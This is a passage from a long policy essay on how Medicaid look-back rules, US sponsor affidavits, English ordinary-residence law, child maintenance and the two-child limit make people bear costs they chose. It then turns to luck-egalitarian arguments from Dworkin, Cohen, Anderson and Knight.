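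Bassett estimated that about 12.2 million older households had too much to qualify for Medicaid but not so much that qualifying was unrealistic. Expectations of nursing home care raised the share of them that gave assets away by 1.8 percentage points on average, or about 220,000 households. At almost $5,000 each, they gave away roughly $1 billion a year, or 3% of what Medicaid then spent on nursing homes. Medicaid lost less than that, because only about 54% of older households would ever have a member in a nursing home, and many of those stays would be short.

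Even this estimate may be too high. People who expected to need care gave more often, but their gifts were not reliably larger. The median gift in the survey was $2,000, while the median household had $23,000 apart from its home. A gift of that size would hardly help someone get down to a limit of a few thousand dollars, which would require parting with nearly everything. Some of Bassett's extra givers may have thought their independent years were ending and wanted to see their grandchildren enjoy the money. But surveys may also miss some gifts, since a person hiding a gift from Medicaid may not mention it to an interviewer.

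The largest gifts came from married households where a spouse thought entering a nursing home moderately likely, and gifts were smaller where both thought it very likely. Bassett suggested that the look-back rule explained this, since people close to entering a home were too late to give assets away without penalty. That would also explain why earlier researchers, who had mostly studied people already ill or in care, found so few gifts.

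The figures are higher for people who qualified for Medicaid as soon as they entered a nursing home. *Asset Transfer and Nursing Home Use* (2006), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reported that half of them had transferred less than $5,000 but 13% more than $50,000, counting houses as well as cash. Planners should be common in this group, because anyone who pays for their own care first will qualify later.

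### Before and after 2006

The 2006 change let economists test directly whether the rules deter people from giving assets away. In *Medicaid and long‐term care*, Junhao Liu and Anita Mukherjee compared older people who thought they were likely to need a nursing home with those who thought they had little or no chance of needing one. The second group had no reason to respond to the new rules, so the change in their gifts after 2006 shows what would have happened without the law. Any extra fall in the first group's gifts is then the effect of the law.

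Liu and Mukherjee found that, over two years, the share of high-risk people giving money to their children fell by about four percentage points, or 11% of the previous level. People with low financial literacy scores responded too. The effect held only for couples, and Liu and Mukherjee suggest that couples have more reason to protect their savings because one partner still has to live on them.

*Medicaid and long‐term care* is less convincing on the fall in the amount given than on the fall in the number of givers. Average gifts fell by $4,860, or 90%, and the paper attributes most of this to people who stopped giving altogether. For 11% fewer givers to account for most of a 90% fall, the people who stopped must have been giving nearly all the money. That is possible if a few families had been making very large gifts, but an average that depends on a few families is unstable. In a 2018 summary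 of a draft of the paper, average gifts fell by only $1,700, or 40%, while the drop in the number of givers was almost the same as in the published version.

Baird, Hurd and Rohwedder (2017), in *Transferring Assets to Attain Eligibility for Medicaid Reimbursement of Nursing Home Expenses*, used the Health and Retirement Study to look for strategic gifts before and after the law changed. They found modest gifts by both single people and couples before the change, and detected none afterwards. They estimated that single people's gifts cost Medicaid about $275 million a year before the change and $100 million after it, though the second figure was not statistically different from zero. They concluded that the policy had worked as intended. That may well be right, but failing to detect gifts is weaker evidence than measuring a fall in them, and their conference summary reports no test of whether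 the two cost estimates differ.

The two studies disagree about single people, and the files GAO reviewed differ from both. In GAO's first review, single women made up 65% of approved applicants and over 78% of those who gave assets away. In the second, 13 of the 15 givers were unmarried. Part of the explanation may be that a couple gives money away while both are alive and only the survivor, by then single, applies. Couples who plan can also use the alternatives GAO described, so they have less need to make a gift that brings a penalty.

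Single people respond to Medicaid's rules when enough is at stake. Ricks (2018), in *Homeowner Behavior, Health Status, and Medicaid Payment Eligibility*, studied unmarried homeowners after the same Act ended the unlimited protection of the home. Those likely to need long-term care came to hold between $82,000 and $193,000 less in housing equity than comparable owners. The study concerned the limit on home equity, not the look-back, and owners can reduce their equity without giving anything away, by borrowing or moving somewhere cheaper. But people who rearrange their largest asset to suit one Medicaid rule probably pay attention to the others too.

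### Why British figures would be harder to read

All of these studies are American, and their percentages would not carry over to Britain. Americans' homes are usually exempt, so they have most reason to give away money, and about 84% of the transfers in GAO's first review were cash, shares and other financial holdings. In England, the home usually counts in a single care home resident's means test, so a house is the asset most worth giving away. Fewer English families might do this, but each gift would cost the council much more than $15,152.

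The British test also makes counting difficult because it depends on motive. A total of deprivation findings would leave out every gift that officials accepted as innocent, rightly or wrongly, and would rise if officials became more suspicious, even if nobody gave more. The Ombudsman's 40 or so investigations a year are no substitute. A useful British count would cover all the large gifts officials examined, how many they treated as deprivation, and how much they recovered from the recipients.

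### A small problem or a working rule?

KFF's *Frontline Perspectives on Long-Term Care Financing Decisions and Medicaid Assets Transfer Practices* summarises earlier American research as showing a low incidence of asset transfers and limited savings from tighter rules. A defender of the rules could answer that transfers are rare because the rules deter them.

The files from before 2006 are evidence against that answer, at least for the old rules. Penalties then delayed funding for two people out of 465. Anyone who took advice would have learned that the penalties were easy to avoid, yet only one applicant in ten had a recorded gift, usually a small one. Most people had little to give. The median resident entering a nursing home had $5,794 apart from any house. Some might have been poor because they had given their money away earlier, but residents on Medicaid also reported small gifts in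 the years before they moved in. Of those who had given cash about two years before, 95% had given less than about $15,000.

Evidence after 2006 from two research teams and the South Carolina files suggests that the tighter rules reduced a problem that was already small. The sums are modest. The Congressional Budget Office's forecast for the transfer rules works out at about $480 million a year. The fall that Baird and colleagues estimated for single people, taken at face value, is worth $175 million a year, so couples would have to account for the other $305 million to match the forecast. That weakens the case for the rules as a way to save money, but not the case that they are fair to people who save.

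Some of the fall may also come from people switching to other methods. Officials in more than half of the states GAO interviewed in 2014 said that annuities had become more common in the previous few years, and officials in one state attributed this to the clearer rules for annuities in the 2005 Act. An annuity for a healthy spouse can take money out of the means test just as a gift to a son can, so a study that counts only gifts would count a switch to annuities as deterrence.

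The rules may also deter the wrong people. Spishak-Thomas (2026) studied a related rule that lets states recover their costs from a dead recipient's estate. She suggests that this rule may lead older people on low incomes to avoid enrolling in Medicaid and draw on the value of their homes to pay for care. She notes that policymakers may have intended this, but thinks the policy is worth reconsidering because it recovers so little. If the look-back has a similar effect, some of its savings come from Reif's accidental givers never applying.

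Better data on when people give assets away could show how much the look-back influences behaviour. Researchers would need bank records going back seven or eight years for people who enter nursing homes. If the rule had no influence, gifts 61 to 72 months before an application should be about as common as gifts 49 to 60 months before it. A cluster just outside the five years would mean that people were waiting out the window. If gifts were rare on both sides of the five-year mark, the cause would be less clear, because data from any one state would look the same whether the rule deterred people or they had little interest in giving.

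California's two years without an asset test offer a cleaner experiment. For a period before the test returned, older Californians with more than $130,000 knew it was coming back and could still give money away without penalty. If large gifts to children jumped in the last months of 2025, compared with those in neighbouring states, many people do give assets away when nothing stops them. If they did not, the five-year look-back in other states mostly prevents something few people want to do.

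## Existing rules for those who bring a needy person into a system

Under the rules on gifts, the person who gives money away is usually the person who later needs support, so refusing support puts the cost on whoever made the choice. Stephen Hook was an exception because he lost his benefits over money his partner had spent. In other areas of law, the person who makes the choice and the person in need are nearly always different. For example, a woman might bring her elderly father to live in the United States, or a council might send a disabled boy to foster parents in another county. The woman's decision may add a claimant to the American benefit system, while the council's decision moves an existing need to a new place. Officials can respond by billing whoever made the decision or by giving less to the person in need.

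### The sponsor's contract

Most people who bring a relative to live permanently in the United States must sign an affidavit of support. The Social Security Administration dates the legally enforceable version to 19 December 1997. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements for sponsor's affidavit of support*, the affidavit is a contract in which the sponsor promises to keep the immigrant's income at or above 125% of the federal poverty line. Sponsors must show that they can afford this, normally with three years of tax returns. *US Announces Minimum Income Needed To Sponsor Family for Green Card* (Kessie, 2026) gives the minimum as $27,050 for a household of two in most of the country, plus $7,100 for each extra person. A sponsor who earns too little can add a second sponsor, who also becomes liable for the full support.

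When a sponsored immigrant applies for a federal means-tested benefit, officials add the income and savings of the sponsor and the sponsor's spouse to the immigrant's own. This rule, called sponsor deeming, is in the *Aliens and Nationality* title of the U.S. Code. Officials reassess the sponsor's finances whenever the immigrant has to reapply, so the amount added does not run down over time as notional capital does.

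If the immigrant gets the benefit anyway, the agency that paid it "shall request reimbursement" from the sponsor. If the sponsor does not agree within 45 days to start paying, the agency can sue, up to ten years after the immigrant last received the benefit. Some help is exempt, including emergency medical care, school meals and immunisations.

### Divorce does not end the promise

The sponsor's duty ends when the immigrant becomes a citizen or has credit for 40 quarters of work, which takes about ten years. The immigrant can also count quarters that a parent worked while the immigrant was under 18, or that a spouse worked during the marriage. No quarter after 1996 counts if the immigrant received a federal means-tested benefit during it, so claiming benefits can prolong the sponsor's liability.

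According to Thronson's *Affidavits Are Forever* (2022), the duty also ends if either person dies, if the immigrant gives up permanent residence and leaves the country, or if the immigrant obtains permanent residence again on a new and independent basis. Divorce does not end it. In Thronson's example, Julia sponsors her husband Peter, and officials still count her income when he applies for Medicaid after they divorce.

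Peter can also sue Julia for support. Suppose he lives alone and earns $8,000 a year. On the 2026 figures, 125% of the poverty line for one person is $19,950, so Julia owes him $11,950 a year. Thronson records that courts have rejected sponsors' arguments that the immigrant should find work or that the immigrant tricked them into signing. Some women have had to keep supporting husbands who abused them. If the immigrant never naturalises and works little, the duty can last for life, and the sponsor cannot end it.

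Julia chose to sponsor Peter and signed a form that spelled out the consequences. That is a better reason to charge her for his ordinary needs than to make her support a man who beat her. Congress suspended deeming for immigrants abused by a spouse or parent, but gave abused sponsors no similar relief.

### A bill that seldom arrives

In 2009, GAO published an estimate that about 4.2 million people were living in the United States under enforceable affidavits in 2007. It surveyed the states and found that only Connecticut and New York had tried to make sponsors repay. Connecticut had suspended its efforts in March 2007, after legal aid organisations questioned whether its policy was lawful. The Social Security Administration had a nationwide repayment policy for SSI, but its offices had never pursued a sponsor.

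Officials told GAO that pursuing sponsors for repayment can cost more than it brings in. Deeming disqualifies immigrants with well-off sponsors before any benefits are paid, so those who qualify tend to have poor sponsors. GAO thought recovery might be worthwhile where an immigrant got help under a hardship exception because a wealthy sponsor refused to pay.

Later governments have promised to enforce sponsors' duties better. President Trump issued a memorandum on them in May 2019, and HHS (2019), the federal health department, followed it with instructions to the states on cash assistance. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump Administration is demanding repayment by sponsors of immigrants of public benefits* (2025) calls the law "rarely enforced" and reports that the department sent at least ten letters in December 2025 demanding repayment for relatives on Medicaid. Two months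 later, Senator Jim Banks complained that he could find no record of federal agencies asking for repayment, as Fox News' *GOP firebrand urges Trump agencies to claw back massive taxpayer benefits* reports. The letters are an exception, but there were very few of them relative to the millions of sponsors.

The government has put more effort into checking sponsors before they sign. Since 31 August 2026, a new version of the Affidavit of Support has let officials obtain sponsors' credit reports (Jackson Hertogs, *USCIS Requires Use of New Edition of Affidavit of Support*, 2026).

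Immigrants enforce the contract far more often than agencies do. Thronson cites federal lawsuits from more than twenty states, besides the many claims that state courts hear in divorce cases.

### When the sponsor does not pay

Officials count a sponsor's income even if the sponsor gives the immigrant nothing. If the immigrant could not obtain food and shelter without the benefit, officials count only what the sponsor actually provides. This exception lasts twelve months, and officials can renew it after reviewing the case. They must report the names of the sponsor and the immigrant to the federal government.

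This protection depends on whether officials consider hardship before they require the sponsor's financial papers. GAO found that some offices did, while others insisted on seeing the papers first. At those offices, an immigrant whose sponsor had disappeared or would not hand over the papers could lose the benefit. One local official worried that this meant refusing people whose sponsors had in effect abandoned them.

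Most immigrants never got that far. Many had to wait five years before they could claim the main benefits. Staff told GAO that others withdrew their applications when they heard about deeming, because they did not want to bother their sponsor or feared that the sponsor would be billed. In 69% of the responses to GAO's survey, state officials said that deeming had seldom or never happened in the previous two years. The rule may have had more effect than this suggests, because deeming could not happen once people had withdrawn their applications.

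Suppose a man earning $90,000 sponsors his 68-year-old mother, quarrels with her and stops sending money. Congress intended him to bear the cost of supporting her. In practice, a benefits office that counts his income will refuse her, and it can't reclaim anything from him because it has paid her nothing. She can sue him, but many mothers would rather go without than take a son to court. Unless she sues, he bears the cost only if an agency helps her under the hardship exception and then bills him.

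### Four counties and one young man

English councils owe most of their care duties to people who are "ordinarily resident" in their area. Under section 39 of the Care Act 2014, if a council arranges certain kinds of accommodation elsewhere for someone, including a care home, the law treats him as still living where he lived immediately before. Otherwise, a council could avoid paying for a resident's expensive care by finding him a care home in another county.

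Older legislation contained similar rules, and in July 2015 the Supreme Court had to decide how they fitted together. The case concerned Philip, a young man with severe physical and learning disabilities who could not speak. He was born in Wiltshire, and its council placed him with foster parents in South Gloucestershire when he was five. Wiltshire paid for the placement until he was 18 (Mullins, *A life less ordinary*, 2015). Meanwhile his parents moved to Cornwall. He spent holidays with them but never lived there, and they stayed involved in decisions about his care (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2015). After he turned 18 he moved into a care home in Somerset.

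The government decided that Cornwall should pay because Philip's "base" was his parents' home, as the Legal Action Group's *R (Cornwall Council) v Secretary of State for Health* puts it. Officials had treated an adult who cannot choose where to live like a small child, who normally shares his parents' residence. The Court of Appeal instead chose South Gloucestershire, where Philip had grown up. The Supreme Court rejected the officials' approach, as WLR Daily's *Regina (Cornwall Council and another) v Secretary of State for Health* (2015) records, and by four judges to one chose Wiltshire, which Philip had not visited for 13 years.

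Under the Children Act 1989, officials ignored the time a child spent in a placement when they decided which council was responsible for him, and under the National Assistance Act 1948 they did much the same for adults in care homes. Neither Act dealt clearly with a child who, like this young man, was living in a placement when he turned eighteen. If his years in South Gloucestershire counted from then on, Wiltshire's duty would end because of a placement that Wiltshire had arranged. According to Landmark Chambers' *R (Cornwall Council) v. Secretary of State for Health*, the court interpreted the law in the light of its purpose, so that a council could not avoid paying for an adult by placing him elsewhere as a child.

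Lord Wilson dissented and would have left South Gloucestershire responsible. He had a point about the language, since few people would say that Philip lived in Wiltshire. The majority's answer is easier to defend if "ordinary residence" is a way of deciding who pays, rather than a description of where someone lives. If a young adult's care costs £2,000 a week, forty years of it costs nearly £4.2 million at today's prices. Under a test based on where someone lives, a council with a 17-year-old in its care could save all of that by choosing foster parents across the county boundary.

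Nobody had to prove that Wiltshire chose the foster home to save money. The rule applies to a council that places a child with the best foster parents available as well as to one that wants to be rid of him. Such strictness is harsh on givers like Agnes, but it does much less harm to a council, which has a budget for these costs and already expects to pay for its own residents.

When councils dispute which of them is responsible for someone, regulations require the council already meeting that person's needs to continue during the dispute. The council found responsible then repays it. If the councils cannot agree, they can ask the Secretary of State to decide.

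The rule that a council stays responsible for people it places elsewhere has gaps. If a woman with savings moves herself into a care home in another area and later runs out of money, the council there has to help her, because no other council arranged the move. In 2023, in a dispute between Worcestershire and Swindon, the Supreme Court refused to apply the same principle to free aftercare for psychiatric patients. Worcestershire had placed a woman in Swindon after a hospital stay. Doctors there detained her again, and the court held that Swindon owed her aftercare on discharge, because the mental health legislation contained no equivalent rule. Parliament has since provided for one in the Mental Health Act 2025.

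### Charging parents

Child maintenance is a familiar example of making someone pay for a need they helped to create. When parents in Great Britain live apart and cannot agree on payments, either can apply to the government's Child Maintenance Service, which requires the parent without main care of the child to pay a share of their gross income. On income of up to £800 a week, the basic rates are 12% for one child, 16% for two and 19% for three or more, so a father earning £600 a week pays £72, £96 or £114. He pays less if the child regularly stays with him overnight or if he supports other children at home.

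The Service does not consider whether a father wanted the child. Its rule against hiding money resembles the deprivation rules. If a father who runs a company pays his new wife a large salary for little work, the mother can ask the Service to count the diverted money as his.

An agreement that a sperm donor will have no responsibility for the child does not always protect him from paying maintenance. In 2007 newspapers reported the case of Andy Bathie, a London firefighter who had donated sperm privately to a lesbian couple. After the couple separated, the Child Support Agency, the predecessor of the Child Maintenance Service, pursued him for maintenance. If he had donated through a licensed clinic, he would not have been the legal father and would have owed nothing. Parliament has since changed the law so that a mother's civil partner or wife usually becomes the second legal parent. Under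 that law, the mother's partner would have been liable instead of Bathie.

When the Child Support Agency opened in 1993, officials generally reduced a mother's income support by the amount of child maintenance the father paid, so the payments saved public money but often left the child no better off. Since 2010 officials have ignored maintenance when calculating means-tested benefits, so it adds to the income of the child's household.

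Maintenance adds nothing if the father doesn't pay. The Service can take money from wages and bank accounts, and courts can send a persistent defaulter to prison, but the National Audit Office found in 2022 that only about one separated family in three had an arrangement under which the other parent paid in full. Britain doesn't make up the difference. In Germany, local authorities advance maintenance to the child, up to a fixed amount, and then try to recover it from the parent. They recover less than a quarter of what they pay out, but the child has the money either way.

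### The two-child limit

From 2017 to 2026, Britain's two-child limit restricted benefits for poor families. Universal Credit and child tax credit generally included no child payment for a third or later child born on or after 6 April 2017. By 2025/26 that payment was £292.81 a month, or about £3,500 a year. The limit did not affect Child Benefit, a smaller payment that goes to most families.

George Osborne, then Chancellor, announced the policy in July 2015. The government argued that families on benefits should face "the same financial choices" about having children as families who supported themselves through work. But by April 2025, about six in ten affected households had someone in work.

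Officials did not consider what the parents had known or intended. If a couple had three children while both earned good salaries and one parent then died, the limit would apply to the survivor. The rules made exceptions for some multiple births, adopted children, children living with relatives who had taken them in, and children conceived through rape. The original plan would also have applied the limit from 2019 to new claims for children born before the policy began, even though it could not have influenced their parents' decision to have them. Amber Rudd, the minister responsible for benefits, dropped this part in January 2019.

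The best evidence on births comes from Mary Reader, Jonathan Portes and Ruth Patrick, in *Does Cutting Child Benefits Reduce Fertility in Larger Families?* (2022). They used birth records from before and after April 2017 to compare third and later births with first and second births, and poorer women with better-off ones. A change in births that affected everyone, or all large families, would not distort this comparison. They found that the chance of a poorer woman having a third or later child fell by about 0.36 percentage points, or around 5%, which is a small response to losing about £3,000 a year.

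For every hundred such children who would have been born without the limit, about 95 were born anyway, into households with less money. Some parents may not have heard of the limit before the pregnancy, and some pregnancies were unplanned. Other parents presumably knew and wanted the child regardless. A supporter could say that the policy's main aims were fairness to taxpayers and saving money, not changing behaviour. It did save money, though almost all of the saving came from families who had the children.

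In April 2025 the limit affected about 470,000 households with about 1.7 million children between them. That total includes first and second children, who also lost out because their families pay for food and rent from one budget. In November 2025 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced that the limit would end in April 2026. The government estimated that this would lift 450,000 children out of relative poverty by 2029/30, and the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, put the cost in that year at about £3 billion. That is roughly £6,700 for each child lifted out of poverty, though many more children gain without crossing the poverty line. The poverty figure is a calculation that adds the missing payments to families' incomes. It leaves out any effect on family size, which probably makes little difference because the limit barely changed the number of births.

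Some affected families, including their children, had challenged the limit in court, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in 2021. It accepted that the limit treated children in large families differently, but held that the government had adequate reasons and that the decision was for Parliament.

### Who goes without

These rules all respond to somebody's choice, but they put the loss in different places.

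| Rule | Who chose | If the chooser cannot or will not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment by sponsors | The sponsor | The immigrant keeps the benefit and the agency bears the cost |
| Counting the sponsor's income | The sponsor | The immigrant gets nothing, unless officials accept that she would lack food or shelter |
| Ordinary residence | The council that arranged the placement | Care continues while the councils argue |
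| Child maintenance in Britain | The parents | The child loses the maintenance but keeps any benefits |
| Two-child limit | The parents | The whole household has less to live on |

Withholding support puts pressure on the chooser only if the chooser shares the loss or cares about the person who suffers it. Most parents do both, which makes the two-child limit a favourable case, but even there births fell by only about 5%. The man who has quarrelled with his mother feels almost no pressure, and a council would feel none. If English law had refused to fund Philip's care in the Cornwall case because Wiltshire had sent him away, Wiltshire would have saved money and Philip would have had nowhere to live.

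Governments nevertheless find withholding attractive because it costs almost nothing to administer. Officials who refuse an application don't have to find anyone, prove a debt or go to court. In 1996, Congress tried to make immigrants' sponsors pay in two ways, by refusing benefits to the immigrants and by billing the sponsors. Refusal became part of the ordinary application process in most programmes, but agencies hardly ever billed sponsors.

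Charging people for their choices does not work if they have no money, whereas withholding benefits still can. A government cannot usefully bill a couple on Universal Credit for the cost of their third child. Supporters of the two-child limit could therefore say, correctly, that reducing the family's benefits was the only way to make the parents bear any of the cost. But the children inevitably bore it too, and anyone who finds that unacceptable has to accept that the public will sometimes pay for choices it did not make.

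Sponsorship can avoid this problem because the government can check the sponsor's finances before the relative arrives. An American with an income of $20,000 and no savings who wants to bring in a parent must find a better-off joint sponsor or give up the idea. This can keep poor families apart for years. Few people would accept a similar test for having a baby, so the state finds out whether parents can support a child only after the child is born.

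## Moral arguments for making people bear costs they chose

Sponsors, parents and people who give away their savings can all lose money under these rules because of something they decided to do. The moral argument for this has three steps:

1. Other people owe someone support only when that person has suffered a misfortune.
2. A need that someone chose is not a misfortune.
3. So other people do not have to pay for a need that someone chose.

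The conclusion follows only if society should help the unlucky and no one else. Someone who thinks society should sometimes help the foolish too can agree that a chosen need is no misfortune and still be willing to pay for it.

Philosophers call the view behind this argument luck egalitarianism. In an online comment, Arneson (1999), one of its defenders, described its aim as removing, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. Under this view, inequalities that come from people's own choices may remain.

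The argument applies well to the neighbour in Cumbria who gave £60,000 to a son. People don't choose the illness that puts them in a care home, but the neighbour chose to give the money away, and the council charges only for that choice.

### Louis and his plovers' eggs

In *What Is Equality?*, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981) imagined a wealthy man drawing up his will. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, a third wants a political career, a fourth is a poet who needs little, and a fifth makes sculptures from costly materials. If the father wants his children to be equally satisfied with their lives, he should leave extra to the blind child, who needs more money to live as well as the others. But he should also leave extra to the playboy, who needs champagne to be as content as other people are with beer. Dworkin thought most people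 would accept the blind child's claim and reject the playboy's, with the politician's and the sculptor's claims somewhere in between.

Dworkin's best-known example is Louis, who needs old claret and plovers' eggs to be as satisfied as other people are with ordinary food. Louis deliberately set out to acquire this taste. Dworkin argued that people should have equal shares of resources and live on them as they like, so Louis has no claim to more than anyone else.

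Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agreed that Louis should get nothing extra, but his reason was that "we egalitarians do not finance expensive tastes which people choose to develop". This reason depends on how Louis came to have the taste, whereas Dworkin would give the same answer if Louis had been born with it.

Dworkin and Cohen disagree about Paul, who loves photography but cannot afford it. Fred has the same amount of money and loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul could go fishing just as easily, but he hates it and cannot help that. Under Dworkin's equal shares, Paul has no claim to a subsidy. Cohen would subsidise his photography because he regards Paul's expensive taste as bad luck.

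Cohen proposed asking whether a person could have avoided a disadvantage and whether they could overcome it now. If they could have avoided it, they have no claim. If they could not have avoided it but could overcome it, they can ask for help overcoming it, but usually not for compensation if they leave it as it is. Under this test, the woman who gave her brother £25,000 to qualify for Universal Credit has no claim even if he refuses to return the money, because she could have kept it. Regulation 50 treats her the same way.

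### When is a need chosen?

Many needs are partly chosen. Cohen described a man whose favourite music is expensive to hear. The man may be glad he loves it, and might choose to love it again, but he did not choose its price. Cohen thought the man could reasonably accept responsibility for his taste while denying responsibility for its cost.

According to Knight's *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (2009), Cohen later gave up the view that a chosen disadvantage never deserves compensation. He made an exception for some expensive tastes that people had because they judged the things they liked to be valuable. Agnes gave her niece $45,000 because she thought medical school was worth paying for, and most people who give money to their families could say something similar. If the exception covered gifts as well as tastes, the claim that a chosen need is no misfortune would apply mainly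 to people who had acted carelessly or cynically.

Someone who deliberately acquires a need may still have a claim to help in meeting it. Dworkin and Cohen both discussed Jude, who was content with very little until he read Hemingway and wanted to go to bullfights. Suppose most people need 10 units of money to be reasonably satisfied, and Jude used to need 4 but now needs 7. He should get 4 if chosen tastes never count, and 10 if everyone gets an equal share. Cohen saw nothing unjust in giving Jude the 7 he needs to travel to Spain, since he would still have less money than other people and be no happier. But Cohen was uneasy about this solution because it counted both money and satisfaction without saying how to weigh one against the other.

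Deprivation law is more lenient than Cohen's test. The claimant who lost his savings speculating on the stock market could have avoided the loss, so he has no claim under that test. He nevertheless kept his right to income support. Delores gambled her money away and still qualified for Medicaid. If the law rested on the principle that other people should not have to pay for needs a person chose, both would have been refused.

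Cohen's article contains a narrower reason that fits the British rule better. He considered a man who buys his food at Fortnum's, an expensive London shop, because he cannot be bothered to walk to the market. Cohen thought that if other people had to pay for this avoidable waste, the man would in effect be exploiting them. The same complaint applies more strongly to people who give their savings away so that others will have to support them. Someone who accepts this complaint can support a deprivation rule without believing that people should bear the cost of every need they choose.

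### The driver at the roadside

Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, rejected the idea that people lose their claim to help by choosing badly. She coined the term "luck egalitarianism" and took her hardest cases from its strictest defender, Eric Rakowski (*Equal Justice*, 1991). In one, a driver with no insurance makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. The ambulance crew learn that he was at fault and uninsured, and leave him to die. On Rakowski's principles, even if the crew rescued him and a court later found him at fault, he would still have no right to stay on a ventilator.

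If the driver survives but loses his sight, the same principle would let the post office turn away his guide dog while admitting the dog of someone born blind. The principle would also apply to people who did nothing wrong. Firefighters and miners would have no claim to public medical care if they were injured, because they chose dangerous work, and people who build near the San Andreas fault would get no disaster relief. Anderson pointed out that other people want the food, metal and protection that those in dangerous jobs provide, and cannot disclaim responsibility for the risks they have asked these workers to run.

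Most luck egalitarians did not want to leave the driver to die. They usually answered that the state should make everyone buy insurance, because people are bad at looking after their own interests. Anderson thought a state that gave this reason would show its citizens little respect, since it would be telling them they were too stupid to run their own lives. Her description of luck egalitarians is open to dispute, and Christiano (1999) argued that they need not accept it.

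Anderson thought society's duty to help with a loss should depend on what the person lost, not on what caused it. She thought a society of equals should guarantee everyone some goods, including food, shelter, medical care and whatever people need to take part as equal citizens, and that people should bear the risk of losing anything else. If a driver's carelessness injures her leg and kills her son, she may suffer far more from his death than from the injury. On Anderson's view, society owes her treatment for the leg but no compensation for the grief.

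One worry is that people will be reckless if they know others will rescue them. Anderson answered that the guarantee is limited, and that most adults who can work would have to do so to get what it covers. She also allowed the state to act before the loss, by banning building in places where disasters are likely or taxing those who build there to cover the extra cost of relief. But it could not let them take the risk and then abandon them.

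This objection is stronger against some deprivation rules than others. The woman who gave money to her brother gets nothing from the DWP for food or rent for nine months, which is the kind of treatment Anderson condemned. Medicaid can leave someone who needs a nursing home with no way to pay for it. The objection applies much less to an English council that provides the care and then bills the giver or the son, provided that it leaves the giver enough to live on. Anderson's objection is therefore mainly to how officials collect the cost, and it does not rule out taking the £60,000 back from the son.

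### What is owed whatever someone chose

Knight (2015), in *Abandoning the Abandonment Objection*, set out the objection formally: no plausible theory of justice abandons people to severe harm, luck egalitarianism does, and so luck egalitarianism is not plausible. He considered seven replies that luck egalitarians could make. Several of them help the driver much more than they help someone who gave money away on purpose.

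Nicholas Barry replied that truly free and informed choices are rare, because people often do not know the risks or choose from a much worse position than others. Knight was not convinced, because hardly anyone in the driver's situation could blame an illegal turn on a disadvantaged upbringing. Someone who took a lawyer's advice before giving away a house would have an even weaker excuse.

Paula Casal and Barry have also defended a combined view, under which society guarantees everyone a minimum and holds people responsible for their choices only above it. Knight objected that guaranteeing the minimum could require taking far too much from others. Suppose that 100 units is enough to live on, and that people's choices have left half the population with 200 each and the other half with 99.9. If the only way to bring everyone up to 100 was to leave everyone with exactly 100, this view would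 require half the people to lose 100 units each so that the others could gain a tenth of a unit each.

The objection works only because Knight ruled out moving a tenth of a unit from one half to the other. Helping people is usually less wasteful than in Knight's example, and in those cases the objection doesn't defeat the minimum. Defenders of the minimum could also treat it as very important without giving it absolute priority, and refuse to accept an enormous loss for a tiny improvement.

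Kok-Chor Tan reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He restricted luck egalitarianism to people who already have enough, and left everyone below that level to what he called humanitarianism. Knight replied that an injured citizen's claim to cheap, life-saving treatment looks like a matter of justice. If it were only kindness, it would be hard to explain why the state could force taxpayers to fund it.

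Knight preferred replies that do not rely on a separate minimum. One uses the economist Marc Fleurbaey's example of Bert, a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet because he likes the wind in his hair. A serious crash may change Bert so much that it would be unfair to make him bear the whole cost of what he did before it. This argument might help the woman who signed over her house at 72 and has dementia at 82, since illness may have changed her more than a crash would change Bert, but it would not help someone who gave money away last week.

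Knight also replies that people who take the same risk should share the results. He supposed that Bert would have 10 units if he did not crash, and 9.9 on average, allowing for the chance of a crash. If a crash would leave him with nothing, these figures mean that one rider in a hundred crashes. The other 99 could each give up 0.1, which would bring the injured rider up to 9.9. Only people who had made the same choice as Bert and been luckier would give anything up to help him.

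Under this arrangement, Agnes would have a good claim, because she gave her money away while she was healthy and most people in her position would not have needed a nursing home four years later. The neighbour in Cumbria would have no claim, because someone who gives away £60,000 when about to enter a care home is certain to end up poor, and so is not gambling.

Knight also argued that nobody knows whether people have free will, so a government should never treat anyone as wholly responsible. That would reduce the neighbour's share of the blame, but also that of everyone else who has made a bad choice. Anderson gives a firmer reason to feed and care for the neighbour, which is that some goods are too important for anyone to lose through a bad decision.

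### Ten people and a hundred units

Louis chose a need of his own, whereas parents make a choice that gives their children needs, as would firms that made artificial minds with needs. Anderson reports that Rakowski treats wanting a child like any other expensive taste. In his view, once people have divided resources fairly, two of them cannot oblige everyone else to accept a smaller share by deciding to have a baby, so the parents must provide for the child out of what they have.

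Suppose ten people share 100 units of land equally, 10 each. One of them then has two children, and the other parent has died. The table compares four possibilities. In the last, everyone is guaranteed at least 6 units, and the parent contributes as much as she can before the others do.

| | Each of the nine others | Parent | Each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the children | 10 | 10 | – |
| Everyone funds the children | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
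| Parent funds the children alone | 10 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Guaranteed minimum of 6 | 9.11 | 6 | 6 |

If everyone funds the children, each of the other nine loses 1.67 units, or 15 in total, because of a decision they had no part in. If the parent supports them alone, she has to divide 10 units among three people. She would need 30 to give each child a full share and keep her own.

If all ten people had two children each, it would make no difference who paid, because thirty people would have 3.33 units each under either rule. The dispute arises only when some people have more children than others.

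The strongest objection to Rakowski is that the two children have a third of what their neighbours have and did nothing to cause it. Anderson notes that most luck egalitarians disagree with Rakowski for this reason. They argue that children are not responsible for their parents' poverty or decision to have them, so growing up poor is bad luck, and society should compensate them for it. Rakowski also accepts that other people owe support for misfortune, so this principle counts against him here.

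Rakowski could reply that the children should look to their parent, who created the problem. But she has only 10 units, so no court can make her hand over 20. Even if she is responsible, the nine others still have to decide what to do about the shortfall.

With a minimum of 6, the two children need 12 units. The parent gives up 4, so the others have to provide 8, or 0.89 each, about half of what they would lose if everyone shared equally. The weakness of this arrangement is that the parent is already at the minimum, so she would give up nothing more for a third child, and the others would have to provide all 6 units. Supporters of the two-child limit had a similar worry, though few parents seem to have made this calculation.

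### Paying for a benefit nobody asked for

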